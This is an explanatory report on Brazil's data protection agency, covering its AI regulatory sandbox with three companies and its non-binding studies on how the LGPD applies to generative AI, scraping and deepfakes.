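# The Brazilian data protection agency's AI regulatory sandbox and technical studies on generative AI

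## How the ANPD set up its AI sandbox

Brazil's National Data Protection Agency (Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, ANPD) enforces the General Data Protection Law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, LGPD), which Congress passed in 2018, and can fine organisations that break it. Outside its enforcement cases, the ANPD studies artificial intelligence. It runs a regulatory sandbox, in which three companies test AI systems under its supervision, and publishes non-binding studies on subjects such as generative AI, deepfakes and biometrics.

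The federal government created the regulator in 2018 by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it, which Congress did in 2019. According to *Atuação da ANPD* (2024), a guide by the law firm Demarest, the regulator's first legal form was explicitly transitional, and in October 2022 a new law made it a public body with its own legal personality. In September 2025, another provisional measure turned the National Data Protection Authority into the present Agency. In addition to the LGPD, the Agency now oversees Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, as Rodrigues reported in *ANPD recebe contribuições para agenda regulatória 2027-2028* (2026).

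### The law behind the experiment

The LGPD covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information on health, race, religion, political opinion or biometrics. An organisation needs a legal basis to process either kind, such as consent, a legal obligation, a contract or its legitimate interests, although legitimate interests are not enough for sensitive data. Under the law's general principles, the organisation may use only the data its purpose requires (necessity) and must give people clear and accessible information about what it does with their data (transparency). The necessity principle is hard to apply to systems that learn from very large datasets.

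Article 20 lets a person request a review of any decision, such as a credit score, that affects their interests and is based solely on automated processing of personal data. This excludes decisions in which a human takes part, and the article does not require a human to carry out the review. On request, the organisation must also explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

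The law also distinguishes anonymised from pseudonymised data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes but keeps the list matching codes to names, it has pseudonymised its records, and the LGPD still applies. The records are anonymised only when nobody can link them to a patient by reasonable means. The law generally does not apply to anonymised data, so a company that wrongly believes its data is anonymised may be breaking the law.

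Brazil still had no general AI law in September 2026. The main proposal, bill 2338/2023, reached the Senate in May 2023 and would regulate AI systems according to their risk. In December 2024 the Senate passed an amended version, which would have the ANPD coordinate a national system of AI regulators, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Lobato's *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, dated 2 September 2026, described AI bills as still pending in Congress. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, a 2026 law firm article, presents the sandbox as the agency's alternative to waiting for those bills to pass.

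### Borrowing the idea

Software developers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment where they can run a program without endangering anything outside it. Regulators borrowed the term for time-limited schemes in which companies try out new products under supervision. Complementary Law 182 of 2021, which was meant to help startups, provides a basis for such schemes in Brazil. It allows a regulator to give companies temporary permission to test innovative products under simplified conditions, and to suspend some of its rules during the tests.

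The ANPD's technology and research unit had been studying sandboxes since 2022. In May 2023 the ANPD partnered with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The ANPD (2023) credited the bank with sharing methods, knowledge and experience from sandboxes elsewhere in the region. That October the ANPD consulted the public on a paper written by nine people, four of them CAF staff or consultants.

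The partnership's first product was an ANPD technical study of sandboxes that other data protection authorities had run. The consultation paper *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023) summarised the main cases. The United Kingdom's regulator had been running experiments since 2019 and had one of the most mature programmes. Norway's had concentrated on responsible AI, and Colombia's on building privacy into AI systems from the start. France's had just invited AI projects from public services, and Singapore's was testing privacy-enhancing technologies. None had yet run a sandbox on algorithmic transparency that included generative AI, which was the aim of the Brazilian pilot.

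The ANPD concluded from these cases that a regulator could use a sandbox to learn about a technology before writing rules for it, and that outsiders such as academics, civil society groups and other public bodies should take part. Guedes and colleagues openly stated a further motive, which was to strengthen the ANPD's position as the possible central authority for AI in Brazil. They chose to examine the legal question of what Article 20 requires in practice when an organisation has to explain an automated decision.

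### What the public was asked, and what it changed

The call for contributions opened at the start of October 2023 with 17 questions. Some were about whether the sandbox should accept generative AI, systems already in use, public bodies or large companies. Others were about how to choose projects, how to protect the people whose data the tests would use, and whether the ANPD should suspend any rules. The paper proposed a programme of 18 to 24 months, including nine to twelve months of testing.

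On 31 October, the day before contributions were due, the ANPD extended the deadline to 1 December to widen the dialogue and give contributors more time. It received 71 contributions. Private companies and business groups sent 35 of them, individual citizens 15, civil society 10, academia 6 and the public sector 5, according to LegisMap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*. Business therefore supplied about half of the contributions, which matters where the ANPD cites the balance of opinion as a reason for a rule.

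One contribution, *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, came from ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, and UERJ Reg, a regulation research group at the State University of Rio de Janeiro. They asked the ANPD to focus the sandbox on personal data and to set objective criteria for choosing projects. Both ideas appear in the later rules, although other contributors may well have made the same points.

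The consultation's influence is easier to trace in an August 2024 legal opinion from the Attorney General's Office (Advocacia-Geral da União, AGU), whose lawyers advise the ANPD. AGU (2024) reviewed the draft rules and the reasons for them. Of the 69 answers on who should be eligible, 64 favoured opening the sandbox to both the public and private sectors, and the draft did so. The draft also followed suggestions from the consultation in giving priority to generative AI, public bodies and startups. Contributors also persuaded the ANPD to state that taking part would not certify a company as compliant with the law. Without that rule, a participant could have advertised its place in the sandbox as official approval.

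### Are participants excused from the law?

The AGU's lawyers concluded that the ANPD could run a sandbox without first issuing a regulation. Complementary Law 182 gives public bodies a general authorisation to run sandboxes, and the LGPD requires the ANPD to analyse the likely impact of a rule before adopting it. The pilot would supply evidence for such an analysis on AI. Since it would not suspend any existing rules, a call for participants was enough to govern it.

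The lawyers objected, however, to a clause in the draft that exempted participants from fines for infringing the LGPD if they kept to the sandbox's rules and followed the ANPD's guidance in good faith. They thought that such a blanket promise weakened the duty to obey the law, and that the ANPD could decide on a penalty only once it knew the facts of a case. They recommended deleting the clause or replacing it with a warning that sanctions would apply.

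The final rules took the opposite approach. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, Wimmer (2024), the director responsible for the file, proposed wording under which infringements found during the tests would not lead to sanction proceedings, on the same conditions of good faith. The ANPD would instead guide the company back to compliance. This is broader than an exemption from fines, because the ANPD cannot impose even a formal warning without proceedings. Wimmer relied on the AGU's own general guidance on sandboxes, which recommends supervision that guides more than it punishes.

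Participants must therefore still meet all their duties under the LGPD, and Wimmer stressed that the call does not suspend any part of the law. The concession affects only how the ANPD responds to a breach. A person harmed by a test could still go to court, since civil liability comes from legislation that the ANPD cannot waive.

### Wimmer's other changes

The draft defined algorithmic transparency as technical and administrative measures for complying with Article 20. Wimmer rewrote this to require clear, adequate and accessible information about the criteria and procedures an AI system uses, so that the people affected can understand its results. She also made transparency the main object of the sandbox in a separate article. Data minimisation, privacy by design, the prevention of discrimination and the rights of data subjects, including children, became complementary subjects.

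Several of her changes made it easier to apply. She extended the application period from 15 to 45 days and removed a requirement that company directors and controlling shareholders declare their personal probity. The technology unit had copied that rule from the insurance and land transport regulators' sandboxes without explaining why the ANPD needed it. She also allowed companies under court-supervised restructuring to apply, though they still had to produce a certificate on bankruptcy proceedings.

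The draft had barred members of the ANPD's board and its enforcement unit from the committee in charge of the sandbox. Wimmer lifted the ban and listed both among the preferred sources of committee members, all of whom had to be ANPD civil servants. This gives the committee enforcement experience, but it also means that a company may be showing its problems to people who investigate companies like it, which makes the promise about sanctions more important. The AGU had recommended that someone other than the committee hear appeals against its decisions, but Wimmer assigned them to the committee.

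She also added a safeguard for participants, requiring the ANPD to hear a company before removing it from the sandbox. ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 1/2025* (2025) records that the two other directors voting sided with her in the board's vote on 6 and 7 January 2025.

### The wait before the call

Nearly nineteen months passed between the end of the consultation and the opening of applications in June 2025. The clearest explanation on record covers only one step of that period, the AGU's legal opinion. The AGU's lawyer wrote that she had exceeded the 15-day limit because the subject was new and complex and the documents were long.

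The ANPD was also looking for an outside institution to help run the project. DataGuidance's *ANPD invites universities to collaborate in AI and data protection regulatory sandbox* dates the agency's invitation to universities and public institutions to 22 November 2024. The terms of reference, which the ANPD (2025) later corrected, assigned the partner to assess the projects submitted to the future call. The ANPD therefore had a practical reason to find its partner before inviting applications. Judging only from the dates, this may explain the gap of more than five months between the board's vote and the call. The University of São Paulo's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM/USP) later designed the tests, as the ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* sets out.

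### Call 2/2025

The ANPD published the call for participants, Call 2/2025, on 27 June 2025. Under the rules the board had approved, an applicant had to be an organisation with its headquarters or legal representation in Brazil. It had to pay for its own project and declare that it had the technical and economic capacity to carry it out. The AGU had asked for objective proof of that capacity, but Wimmer's version still required only a signed declaration. The ANPD would also check applicants against a public register of companies barred from government contracts.

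The committee then scored the projects on criteria that included innovation, the use of techniques that promote algorithmic transparency, social relevance and positive social impact. Projects earned extra points if they involved generative AI or came from a public body or a startup. The twenty-month programme had places for up to three participants.

Selected participants had to comply with the LGPD throughout, inform the people whose data they used, and follow the committee's recommendations. They could not test their systems on the open market or with the general public. This protects people from unfinished products but limits what the ANPD can learn about how a system behaves in ordinary use. Each participant needed a plan for winding down its project and had to notify the people concerned within 30 days of the end.

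Applications closed on 10 August, according to ABES, the Brazilian software companies' association. Applicants could appeal against the preliminary result, and ANPD's *Formulário de Recurso* gives scores, disqualification and missing documents as examples of what they could contest. The final result followed on 14 October 2025. ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/2025* lists 17 applicants, of which six passed:

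| Rank | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metatext | 17.24 |
| 2 | Synapse | 16.33 |
| 3 | IA Greenworld | 14.10 |
| 4 | Prevvine | 14.00 |
| 5 | Optimize TI | 10.00 |
| 6 | SIAO | 9.15 |

The committee eliminated four applicants for failing one or more of the minimum criteria and declared seven ineligible. It ruled out four of the seven under the article that contains the register check. The results list no company registration number for these four, so the committee may have been unable to run the check. The only government body on the list, the Ministry of Integration and Regional Development, was rejected over its paperwork. Despite the extra points for public bodies, the sandbox included only private companies.

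IA Greenworld beat Prevvine to the last place in the sandbox by a tenth of a point, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* still lists it among the three companies selected on 14 October 2025. Prevvine had replaced it by 18 March 2026, when the first test cycle began, and ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* lists Prevvine as a selected participant. The change probably happened some time before that date, because Prevvine had already submitted its Sandbox Plan, which sets out what each participant will test. It is unclear why IA Greenworld dropped out. Prevvine develops STAIDOC, a medical AI platform built on large language models, so it works in a field where much of the personal data is sensitive.

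## How the three AI systems are tested and what the tests found

The three companies in the sandbox work in finance, transport and medicine. Metatext develops Guardion.AI, a security platform for generative AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction). Financial institutions send Metatext data about their customers. Synapse AI develops Trajetto, which uses real-time data to manage passenger flow on railways. Prevvine has adapted the large language models behind STAIDOC, its medical platform, for Brazil. These models learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language.

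Synapse's partner on Trajetto is Insper, a business school in São Paulo. According to Insper, projects had to be already in development when they applied. The university centre CIAAM/USP designed the tests, and the ANPD's sandbox committee approved the method.

### Two plans before any testing

During a training phase, each company wrote a Sandbox Plan with help from CIAAM/USP and comments from the committee. The plan sets out the system's architecture and data flows, its main risks and the controls against them, the regulators with authority over it, a timetable for six test cycles, and how the company will measure success. Under the ANPD's testing methodology, everything a company declares in the plan is binding once the committee approves it, which makes it harder for the company to redefine success after seeing its results.

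Under the plan's section on trade secrets, the company must identify its confidential information precisely, explain what harm disclosure would do, and separate what the ANPD may publish from what must stay restricted. This lets companies show the regulator information they would not show a competitor, but it also means the public sees less than the testers do.

The plan also includes a discontinuation plan for ending the project, whether on schedule or in an emergency. It must include a timetable, the treatment of any leftover personal data, measures to protect people's rights, and a way to audit the shutdown. Companies update it during testing, adding the circumstances in which they would suspend the system or delete, anonymise or move data. Startups often fail, and without such a plan, one that closed in the middle of a test could leave behind a database of patients or passengers with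 nobody clearly responsible for it.

### A test cycle from start to finish

The first of the six cycles was preparatory. Each of the other five has a pre-test, a test and a post-test phase.

In the pre-test phase, the company completes or updates a technical sheet on its model, data flows, security and connections to outside software. It also rates the technology readiness level (TRL) of each critical element of the system, using a nine-step scale of how close a technology is to operational use. A critical element is a new technology, or a new use of one, that the product's success depends on. The testers then check whether the evidence supports each rating.

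Two more sheets cover overlaps with other regulators and the company's transparency measures, including what it does to comply with Article 20 of the LGPD. The testers look for a technical explanation that an auditor could use and a plainer one for users and the people whose data the system processes. They also examine where transparency conflicts with security or trade secrets.

The test phase differs by company. It can include simulated cases, checks of pseudonymisation, specialist reviews, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers also try conditions and uses that the company did not plan for. If a system works well in the planned cases but badly in others, the ANPD may need to restrict or redefine its use.

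Next, the testers rate each risk by probability and impact and plot the results on a heat map. The suggested risk score is the two ratings multiplied together. On a five-point scale, for example, a data leak with a probability of 2 and an impact of 5 would score 10. If better access controls cut the probability to 1, the remaining risk would score 5. The testers also record whether each control is in place, under way, only planned or not supported by enough evidence, so a company should not get credit for controls it has only planned. The phase ends with a meeting where the testers, the company and the committee discuss the findings.

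In the post-test phase, the testers give each company a written opinion to guide the next cycle. The ANPD and the companies also write "success reports" on what they have learned. These reports are weaker evidence than the testers' opinions because companies may leave questions in them unanswered and the ANPD expects them to help attract applicants to future sandboxes.

Throughout the cycle, the testers compare what a company says with its documents, its technical records and the test results. For example, if a company said it deleted records after 30 days but its logs contained older ones, the testers would note the discrepancy, which could then become a task or a condition for the next cycle.

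The testers sort all this evidence with a matrix of six dimensions:

- how the system works technically
- data, privacy and security
- technological maturity
- the realism of the tests and the expected benefits
- risks and their mitigation
- governance, transparency and what the regulator learns

Where possible, each indicator in the matrix has a starting value and a new value for every cycle, so the ANPD can track a system over time. The matrix only organises evidence and does not produce an overall score. The Cycle 2 score out of 100 comes from a separate framework based on UNESCO's recommendations.

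### HarpIA and the frozen version

For STAIDOC, the testers chose HarpIA, an open-source platform that University of São Paulo researchers built to evaluate systems based on large language models. One part, HarpIA Survey, runs inside the online learning platform Moodle. It gives human evaluators their tasks, passes their prompts to the model, and stores each prompt and answer with the evaluator's judgement. It can also follow a conversation over several turns and locate where the answers get worse. Another part, HarpIA Lab, runs automated tests against standard benchmarks.

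The company must not change its system's model, interface, data flows or prompts, including any standing instructions to the model, during a round of HarpIA tests. For example, if two doctors asked STAIDOC the same question a week apart and got different answers, and Prevvine had updated the model in between, the testers could not tell whether the system was inconsistent or the update had changed the answer. If a company cannot avoid a change, it must announce and justify it beforehand, and the testers may repeat the affected tests or separate them from the rest.

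A freeze is harder to guarantee when a product depends on another company's model, because the supplier may update the model at any time. The technical sheet therefore includes questions about whether outside services update automatically and whether the supplier gives notice.

### Cycle 1: getting ready

Cycle 1 began on 18 March 2026, when CIAAM/USP sent the technical and readiness sheets to Prevvine and Synapse. The ANPD's report on the cycle, published on 2 July according to TozziniFreire, describes preparation rather than full testing. The legal team decided to attend all the technical team's meetings because technical problems could raise legal questions.

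Prevvine needed three rounds of adjustments before HarpIA could communicate properly with STAIDOC. For Cycle 2, the testers planned to have five health professionals from different parts of Brazil write 30 prompts each and check the answers. The meeting schedule indicates that Prevvine's team was to write the evaluation questionnaire. If it did, the company had some influence over how the outside evaluators would judge its product.

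The plan would produce 150 prompts, enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even if none of the 150 answers contained a dangerous error, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%, or 20 dangerous answers per 1,000 medical questions, by the usual statistical rule for a random sample with no failures. The prompts would also not be a random sample of what doctors or patients would ask, because five people would write them for the test.

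The main task for Synapse was to connect securely to CIAAM/USP. Its staff and the university set up a virtual private network, an encrypted link between the two, and agreed on fixed days and times for sending data through it. The university reserved one machine for the tests and gave only project members access to it. Synapse also showed the testers and the ANPD its main algorithms, its database security and its method of pseudonymising data.

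Metatext started later because it had to change its Sandbox Plan. The new version narrowed the tests to the tool's transparency and the anonymisation of the bank customers' data that Metatext receives. The company supplied a map of its data flows, a demonstration video and some code, but the testers still needed explanations of the model's architecture and of how it handled unstructured data such as free text. They had not yet chosen a method or decided whether HarpIA would suit the product.

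The ANPD said it had cut the scope to make Metatext's participation feasible. However, Guardion.AI is a security product, and neither of the remaining subjects directly tests whether it keeps AI agents under control, so a good result would not show that it does. The change also shows that a binding plan can still be renegotiated.

The ANPD listed subjects to follow up in later cycles and stressed that these were not conclusions about whether the companies complied with the law. For Prevvine, they included whether users could trace where STAIDOC's information came from, whether its language suited different audiences, and how someone could record and review its answers. Synapse had to provide more evidence on data governance, risks and security. The ANPD also wanted project files kept on a shared platform instead of emailed to the CIAAM/USP coordinator's university account, as companies had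 been doing. It suggested a guide to help companies run tests with synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones.

### A score out of 100

The testers apply one ethical framework to all three companies. They based it on UNESCO's recommendations on AI because these do not depend on a particular technology and because Brazil already uses UNESCO's principles in its own documents. João Pita Costa, of a UNESCO-affiliated AI research centre in Slovenia, is helping to adapt the framework to the companies. Rijo (2026), in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100*, gave its seven axes and their weights:

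| Axis | Points |
|---|---|
| Human dignity and fundamental rights | 20 |
| Governance and clear accountability | 15 |
| Impact assessment | 15 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and bias | 15 |
| Transparency, explainability and communication | 15 |
| Technical security and robustness | 10 |
| Proportionality and necessity | 10 |

The stated minimum for continuing in the sandbox is 50 points. A company's total also places it in one of four maturity bands, which correspond to ranges on the TRL scale.

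A company can have a high total score despite a serious weakness. Transparency is the sandbox's main focus, but a company with no points for it could still score 85. Technical security counts for only a tenth of the score, although a medical or financial system that leaks data can do great harm. The score is therefore better for finding gaps within one company than for ranking three very different products.

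### Cycle 2: what changed under outside review

In Cycle 1, each company assessed itself against the framework using its own evidence. In Cycle 2, an outside specialist checked the answers against documents, interviews and the company's Sandbox Plan. Prevvine's score fell from 89 points in its self-assessment to 60 after the specialist's review.

Rijo's figures do not imply that Prevvine was dishonest. A reviewer who asks for proof may deduct points for a safeguard that exists but is poorly documented, and a company may interpret a broad ethical question in its own favour. Either way, a score of 89 would have given a regulator far too favourable a picture of what Prevvine could prove. This is only one case, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the ANPD should not rely on self-assessment alone when it supervises AI systems.

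The reviewers came from the University of São Paulo, whose centre had helped the companies write the plans that the specialist then used as evidence. The size of Prevvine's drop is more striking because this connection might have made the reviewers lenient.

Synapse scored 45, five points below the minimum, but the ANPD let it continue under conditions. In the testing method, a condition is an unresolved problem that the company must address and the testers check in the next cycle.

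Keeping Synapse in the pilot is defensible. The sandbox is partly meant to help the ANPD learn from systems with problems, and removing Synapse would have left only two participants. Synapse also cannot offer Trajetto to the general public during the tests, which limits the harm it could do. But if a company can score below the minimum and still continue, the minimum is only a warning. If the ANPD wants to use such a threshold in future rules, it will have to explain when exceptions are justified, or companies will not know what a score of 45 means for them.

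### Prevvine's "anonymous" data

In the finding with the clearest legal consequences, the ANPD's Cycle 2 report reclassified one of Prevvine's data treatments as pseudonymisation, Rijo reported. The company had described it as anonymisation. Pseudonymised data can still be linked to a person, so the LGPD applies in full, and Prevvine needs a legal basis other than its legitimate interests to use health data.

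Medical records are difficult to anonymise because, even without names, details such as a rare disease, an age and a small town may together identify a patient. The technical sheet therefore includes questions for companies about indirect identification and the anonymisation techniques they use. Its examples of techniques include k-anonymity, which makes each record share its identifying details with a minimum number of others, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person.

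In Cycle 3, Prevvine has to prove that its controls against re-identification work. Describing them would not be enough, because the testing method includes measuring the remaining risk of re-identification and testing pseudonymisation. A convincing test would have someone try to identify patients using information that an employee or intruder could realistically obtain.

The same boundary matters for the other two companies. Synapse described its process as pseudonymisation, so it accepted that the law applied. Metatext's case is closer to Prevvine's, because the testers have to verify that the data from financial institutions stays anonymised throughout processing. Free text makes this harder, since a customer's name or account number can appear anywhere in it.

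### How far the results can be relied on

Three companies are too few to show how well Brazilian AI developers in general protect personal data. All three also applied knowing that the regulator would examine their work, and companies with more to hide were probably less likely to apply. The pilot can reveal problems, such as a mistaken claim of anonymisation, but not how common they are.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the findings. The Cycle 1 report includes templates of the technical sheets but not the companies' completed versions. Synapse shared its algorithms in a secure environment, and Metatext gave its code to the university and the ANPD. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the tests and have to trust the testers' account. These limits are reasonable in exchange for access to commercial systems, but they make the scores weaker evidence than reproducible results.

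The ANPD can draw with more confidence on the pilot's procedures, such as checking self-assessments and freezing versions during tests, which may be useful well beyond the sandbox. Rijo noted that the agency's enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 include 20 inspections of AI systems, and described the Cycle 2 report as the clearest public view so far of the criteria the agency is developing for these inspections.

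The timetable for the remaining results is less clear. In early September 2026, Lobato reported that the pilot was in its final phase of testing and that the ANPD expected to publish complete results by the end of October. But the latest event in the Cycle 2 report was a meeting with Metatext on 31 July. The first two cycles had taken about four and a half months, so finishing the other four by the end of October would have required a much faster pace. The work may be further along than the published reports show, as the Cycle 1 report lagged behind it by more than two months. Insper expected the project to run until the end of 2026.

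### A second sandbox, on children's safety online

Lobato reported that the ANPD planned to launch another sandbox by the end of 2026 and run it in 2027. It will address technological problems raised by Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, known as ECA Digital. The ANPD wants to use evidence from the tests in both writing and enforcing its rules.

Age checks are one of the hardest problems under the statute. Services need to estimate users' ages, but asking everyone for identity documents or facial scans to protect children would mean collecting a lot of personal data. Lucas Borges, the ANPD's head of regulation, said that age checks must respect the LGPD's principle of necessity and that companies should not use the data for other purposes.

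The agency should have more technical staff of its own by then. Its technology unit grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September, and its innovation laboratory is setting up an AI centre. In the first sandbox, the ANPD depended on the University of São Paulo to design and carry out the tests.

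## How the ANPD's studies apply data protection law to generative AI

The sandbox covers three specialised products. The ANPD's technology unit has examined wider questions, such as whether a company may train a chatbot on public posts, in the Technology Radar (Radar Tecnológico), a series of studies for general readers. ANPD (2026) lists smart cities and biometrics among the earlier subjects, and the third volume is about generative AI. The fourth covers neurotechnologies and neural data, according to LegisMap's *ANPD internacionaliza debate sobre neurotecnologias com a publicação de versão em inglês*. The fifth is about age checks, and the sixth is about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings made with AI.

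The studies are based on published sources and include no original tests. The sixth volume, *Deepfakes* (Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), reviews articles, technical documents and reports from 2017 to 2026. The generative AI volume draws on academic work and on material from the French, Spanish and Canadian privacy regulators.

The ANPD publishes the series without "establishing institutional positions", and no volume is binding. The agency would have to adopt a regulation to create a new duty. But many of the duties in the studies come from the LGPD, which already binds companies. In *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*, Furtado therefore advised organisations not to overlook the generative AI volume.

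### One study, three editions

The generative AI volume began in 2023 as an internal paper for the ANPD's other units. Two of its five authors, Guedes and Moraes, also worked on the sandbox consultation paper. The agency released the Portuguese original on 29 November 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil’s ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI highlights the dual nature*. ANPD (2024) announced a condensed English version that December, and the full English edition came out on 21 July 2026.

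The new edition, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Costa, Cebrian and colleagues, 2026), appears to be a translation with no change of substance. The think tank's detailed summary of the original describes the same stages of data processing, the same three Brazilian examples and the same unsolved problems with deletion. The new edition includes a note that parts may be out of date. Some clearly are, such as the descriptions of Google's Gemini as a recent launch and of mathematics as a weakness of generative models. The legal analysis is less dated because it depends more on where the models' data comes from than on what the models can do.

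### From a web page to a trained model

Developers often collect training data by scraping, which means using a program to copy material from websites. They may also use archives such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's free collection of web pages, and add books, articles and transcripts. A scraper can copy names, addresses, photographs and opinions along with the other material on a page.

Costa and colleagues state that the LGPD still applies to personal data that is public. Whoever scrapes it needs a legal basis and must respect good faith, purpose and necessity. The website must also protect the personal data it makes available. They warn of significant risks if developers do not delete or anonymise personal data before training, especially sensitive data and data about children, but they do not say which legal basis would cover a large scrape.

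The necessity principle is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A bank building a fraud detector can list the data it needs, such as amounts, dates and locations, but the developer of a chatbot meant to answer questions on any subject could argue that almost any text might be useful. Costa and colleagues do not think the principle forbids large training sets, but they want developers to filter out unnecessary personal data before training starts. Their study gives no test for deciding when a developer has filtered enough. The Future of Privacy Forum called applying the principle to general-purpose models an ongoing challenge.

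During training, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. According to Costa and colleagues, models do not store specific information, because the mathematics obscures the underlying data. But they acknowledge that two kinds of attack might identify people. In a membership inference attack, an attacker queries a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct features of the training data.

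The study later warns that a company sharing a trained model also tends to share the data mathematically embedded in it. This is difficult to reconcile with the study's claim that models store nothing specific. The study leaves open whether the model itself counts as personal data. If it does, every company that downloads a copy may need a legal basis for having it. Alkmin and colleagues come closer to treating the model as personal data, since they list memorisation, which can lead a model to repeat passages from its training data, among the lasting risks of training.

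### Prompts, answers and invented facts

Users can also share personal data through the prompt, the instruction or question they give the model. They paste in emails and attach contracts or medical reports, often without knowing what the provider will do with them. A doctor who gives a patient's history to a system like STAIDOC is sharing someone else's sensitive data. Costa and colleagues note that such a user may, depending on the context, be a "processing agent", the LGPD's term for those responsible for handling personal data.

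They nevertheless reject leaving users to protect themselves. They say developers should design systems that protect privacy and explain clearly what happens to prompts. One of the study's examples is ChatTCU, a writing assistant at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Its contract guarantees the confidentiality of users' conversations, but most users of public chatbots cannot negotiate a contract like that.

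The model's answer may also contain personal data, even if nobody trained the model to provide it. Language models produce likely sequences of words, so an answer can be fluent but false. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to assess a CV, for example, the answer might include a false and damaging claim about the applicant. Costa and colleagues treat this mainly as a threat to the person's image, which in Brazilian law includes reputation as well as appearance. They do not develop an argument from the LGPD's data quality principle, which requires accuracy and seems to apply directly.

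The study leaves open who should be held responsible for the harm. Intent may matter where liability depends on fault, but a developer rarely intends a particular false statement. Intent matters less under strict liability. Costa and colleagues want a clear chain of responsibility among everyone involved, but do not say how to divide that responsibility.

The chain can become long because companies often build on each other's models. A developer might sell access to a general model, which a second company fine-tunes (trains further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions about insurance. If that company uses customers' prompts for more training, the cycle begins again. According to the study, it is difficult to say when processing ends in such a system, or how someone who had consented could effectively withdraw consent.

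The study's most practical recommendation is for developers to be transparent about their data by documenting its sources, how they combined and filtered it, and what they did to keep personal data out. Regulators could check these records, which would also help people exercise their rights.

### A post about a teacher

Suppose a parent writes a public post complaining that Ana Lima, a teacher in Recife, missed a month of lessons because she was in hospital with depression. A scraper copies the post, and a developer trains a model on it. A year later, someone asks a chatbot about Lima, and it repeats the story.

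The scraper needs a legal basis for copying the post. The LGPD waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the parent, not Lima, published this information. The information also concerns her health, so legitimate interests are not a sufficient legal basis. The developer must justify its own use of the data and explain why it needs a named teacher's medical history for a general chatbot. Removing her name before training might not have anonymised the post.

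The company running the chatbot is accountable for the answer, even if it bought the model. If a headteacher asks the question and copies the answer into a staff file, the school needs a justification for keeping it. Lima may not know that any of this has happened, and so may be unable to object.

If Ana Lima does find out and the parent deletes the post, the scraped copy may survive in an archive. The developer can remove it from the next training set, but the current model has no separate record of her to delete. The developer could block answers about her, though this might also hide accurate information about other people with the same name. Retraining without the post would be more thorough but expensive, and would not change copies of the model that other companies already have.

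Correction is just as difficult, because if the chatbot had invented the claim that someone was dismissed for drunkenness, there might be no false source to correct. Costa and colleagues hold everyone in the supply chain accountable until the personal data is definitively gone, but they do not specify whether blocking an answer is enough or the developer must retrain the model.

### What seven services told their users

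The Future of Privacy Forum saw the ANPD's study as an indication of how the agency might interpret the LGPD in future, and emphasised the study's attempt to balance individual rights with innovation. A study from the technology and society centre at FGV Direito Rio, a law school in Rio de Janeiro, is a better source on whether companies were already meeting their duties, which the ANPD's study did not show.

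In *IA Generativa e LGPD*, Belli, Kremer and colleagues (2025) examined seven services. They chose most by app downloads in the first ten days after launch, and added Meta AI because of its strong position in Brazil. Five researchers separately read each service's privacy policy and related documents and answered 14 yes-or-no questions based on the LGPD and ANPD rules. Each yes earned one point.

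| Service | Score out of 14 | Mentions scraping or use of public data | Gives a legal basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | 11 | Yes | No |
| Meta AI | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot | 8 | No | No |
| Grok | 6 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 5 | No | No |

No service met all the criteria. All seven had a privacy policy, but Grok and DeepSeek had none in Portuguese. Only Gemini and Meta AI identified their data protection officer, and only Claude clearly listed all the rights that the LGPD gives people. Six services mentioned international data transfers, but none gave both the legal mechanism and the destination countries.

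These failures are revealing because the missing information is easy to provide. A company can publish an officer's name without first working out how to delete data from a model. Belli and colleagues argued that gaps in AI regulation could not excuse such omissions. Their results also support the ANPD study's broader claim that people often do not know about scraping.

The scores are less useful for ranking the services. Publishing a privacy policy earns as many points as stating a legal basis for scraping, and a service that does not mention scraping loses two points whether or not it scrapes. The researchers also checked only what companies disclosed, so a company could earn the point by naming a legal basis that an investigation would show to be invalid.

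Belli and colleagues suggested that the ANPD might need to act more forcefully, including through sanctions. This is a fair criticism of relying on studies, since another explanatory report would not make a company publish information it is already required to publish. However, the Radar is only one part of the agency's work. The ANPD has pursued Meta and X over AI training in separate enforcement cases. It also plans to inspect AI systems, though whether those inspections are enough will depend on what they change.

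### A firmer line on deepfakes

The sixth Radar volume was published on 29 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Brazil bans paid ads for deepfakes in final 72 hours before elections*. It takes a firmer position on scraped data than the generative AI volume. Alkmin and colleagues argue that valid consent is unworkable in indiscriminate scraping because people must consent to a specific purpose. They add that a company cannot rely on legitimate interests if it processes faces or voices as biometric data linked to a person, and that posting a video on social media does not make it available for every later use.

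The paper's argument rules out the most convenient justifications. The LGPD has other legal bases for processing sensitive data, but the paper does not identify one that might cover a commercial developer's mass collection of faces. If the argument is accepted, much of the training that relies on such collection would be difficult to defend.

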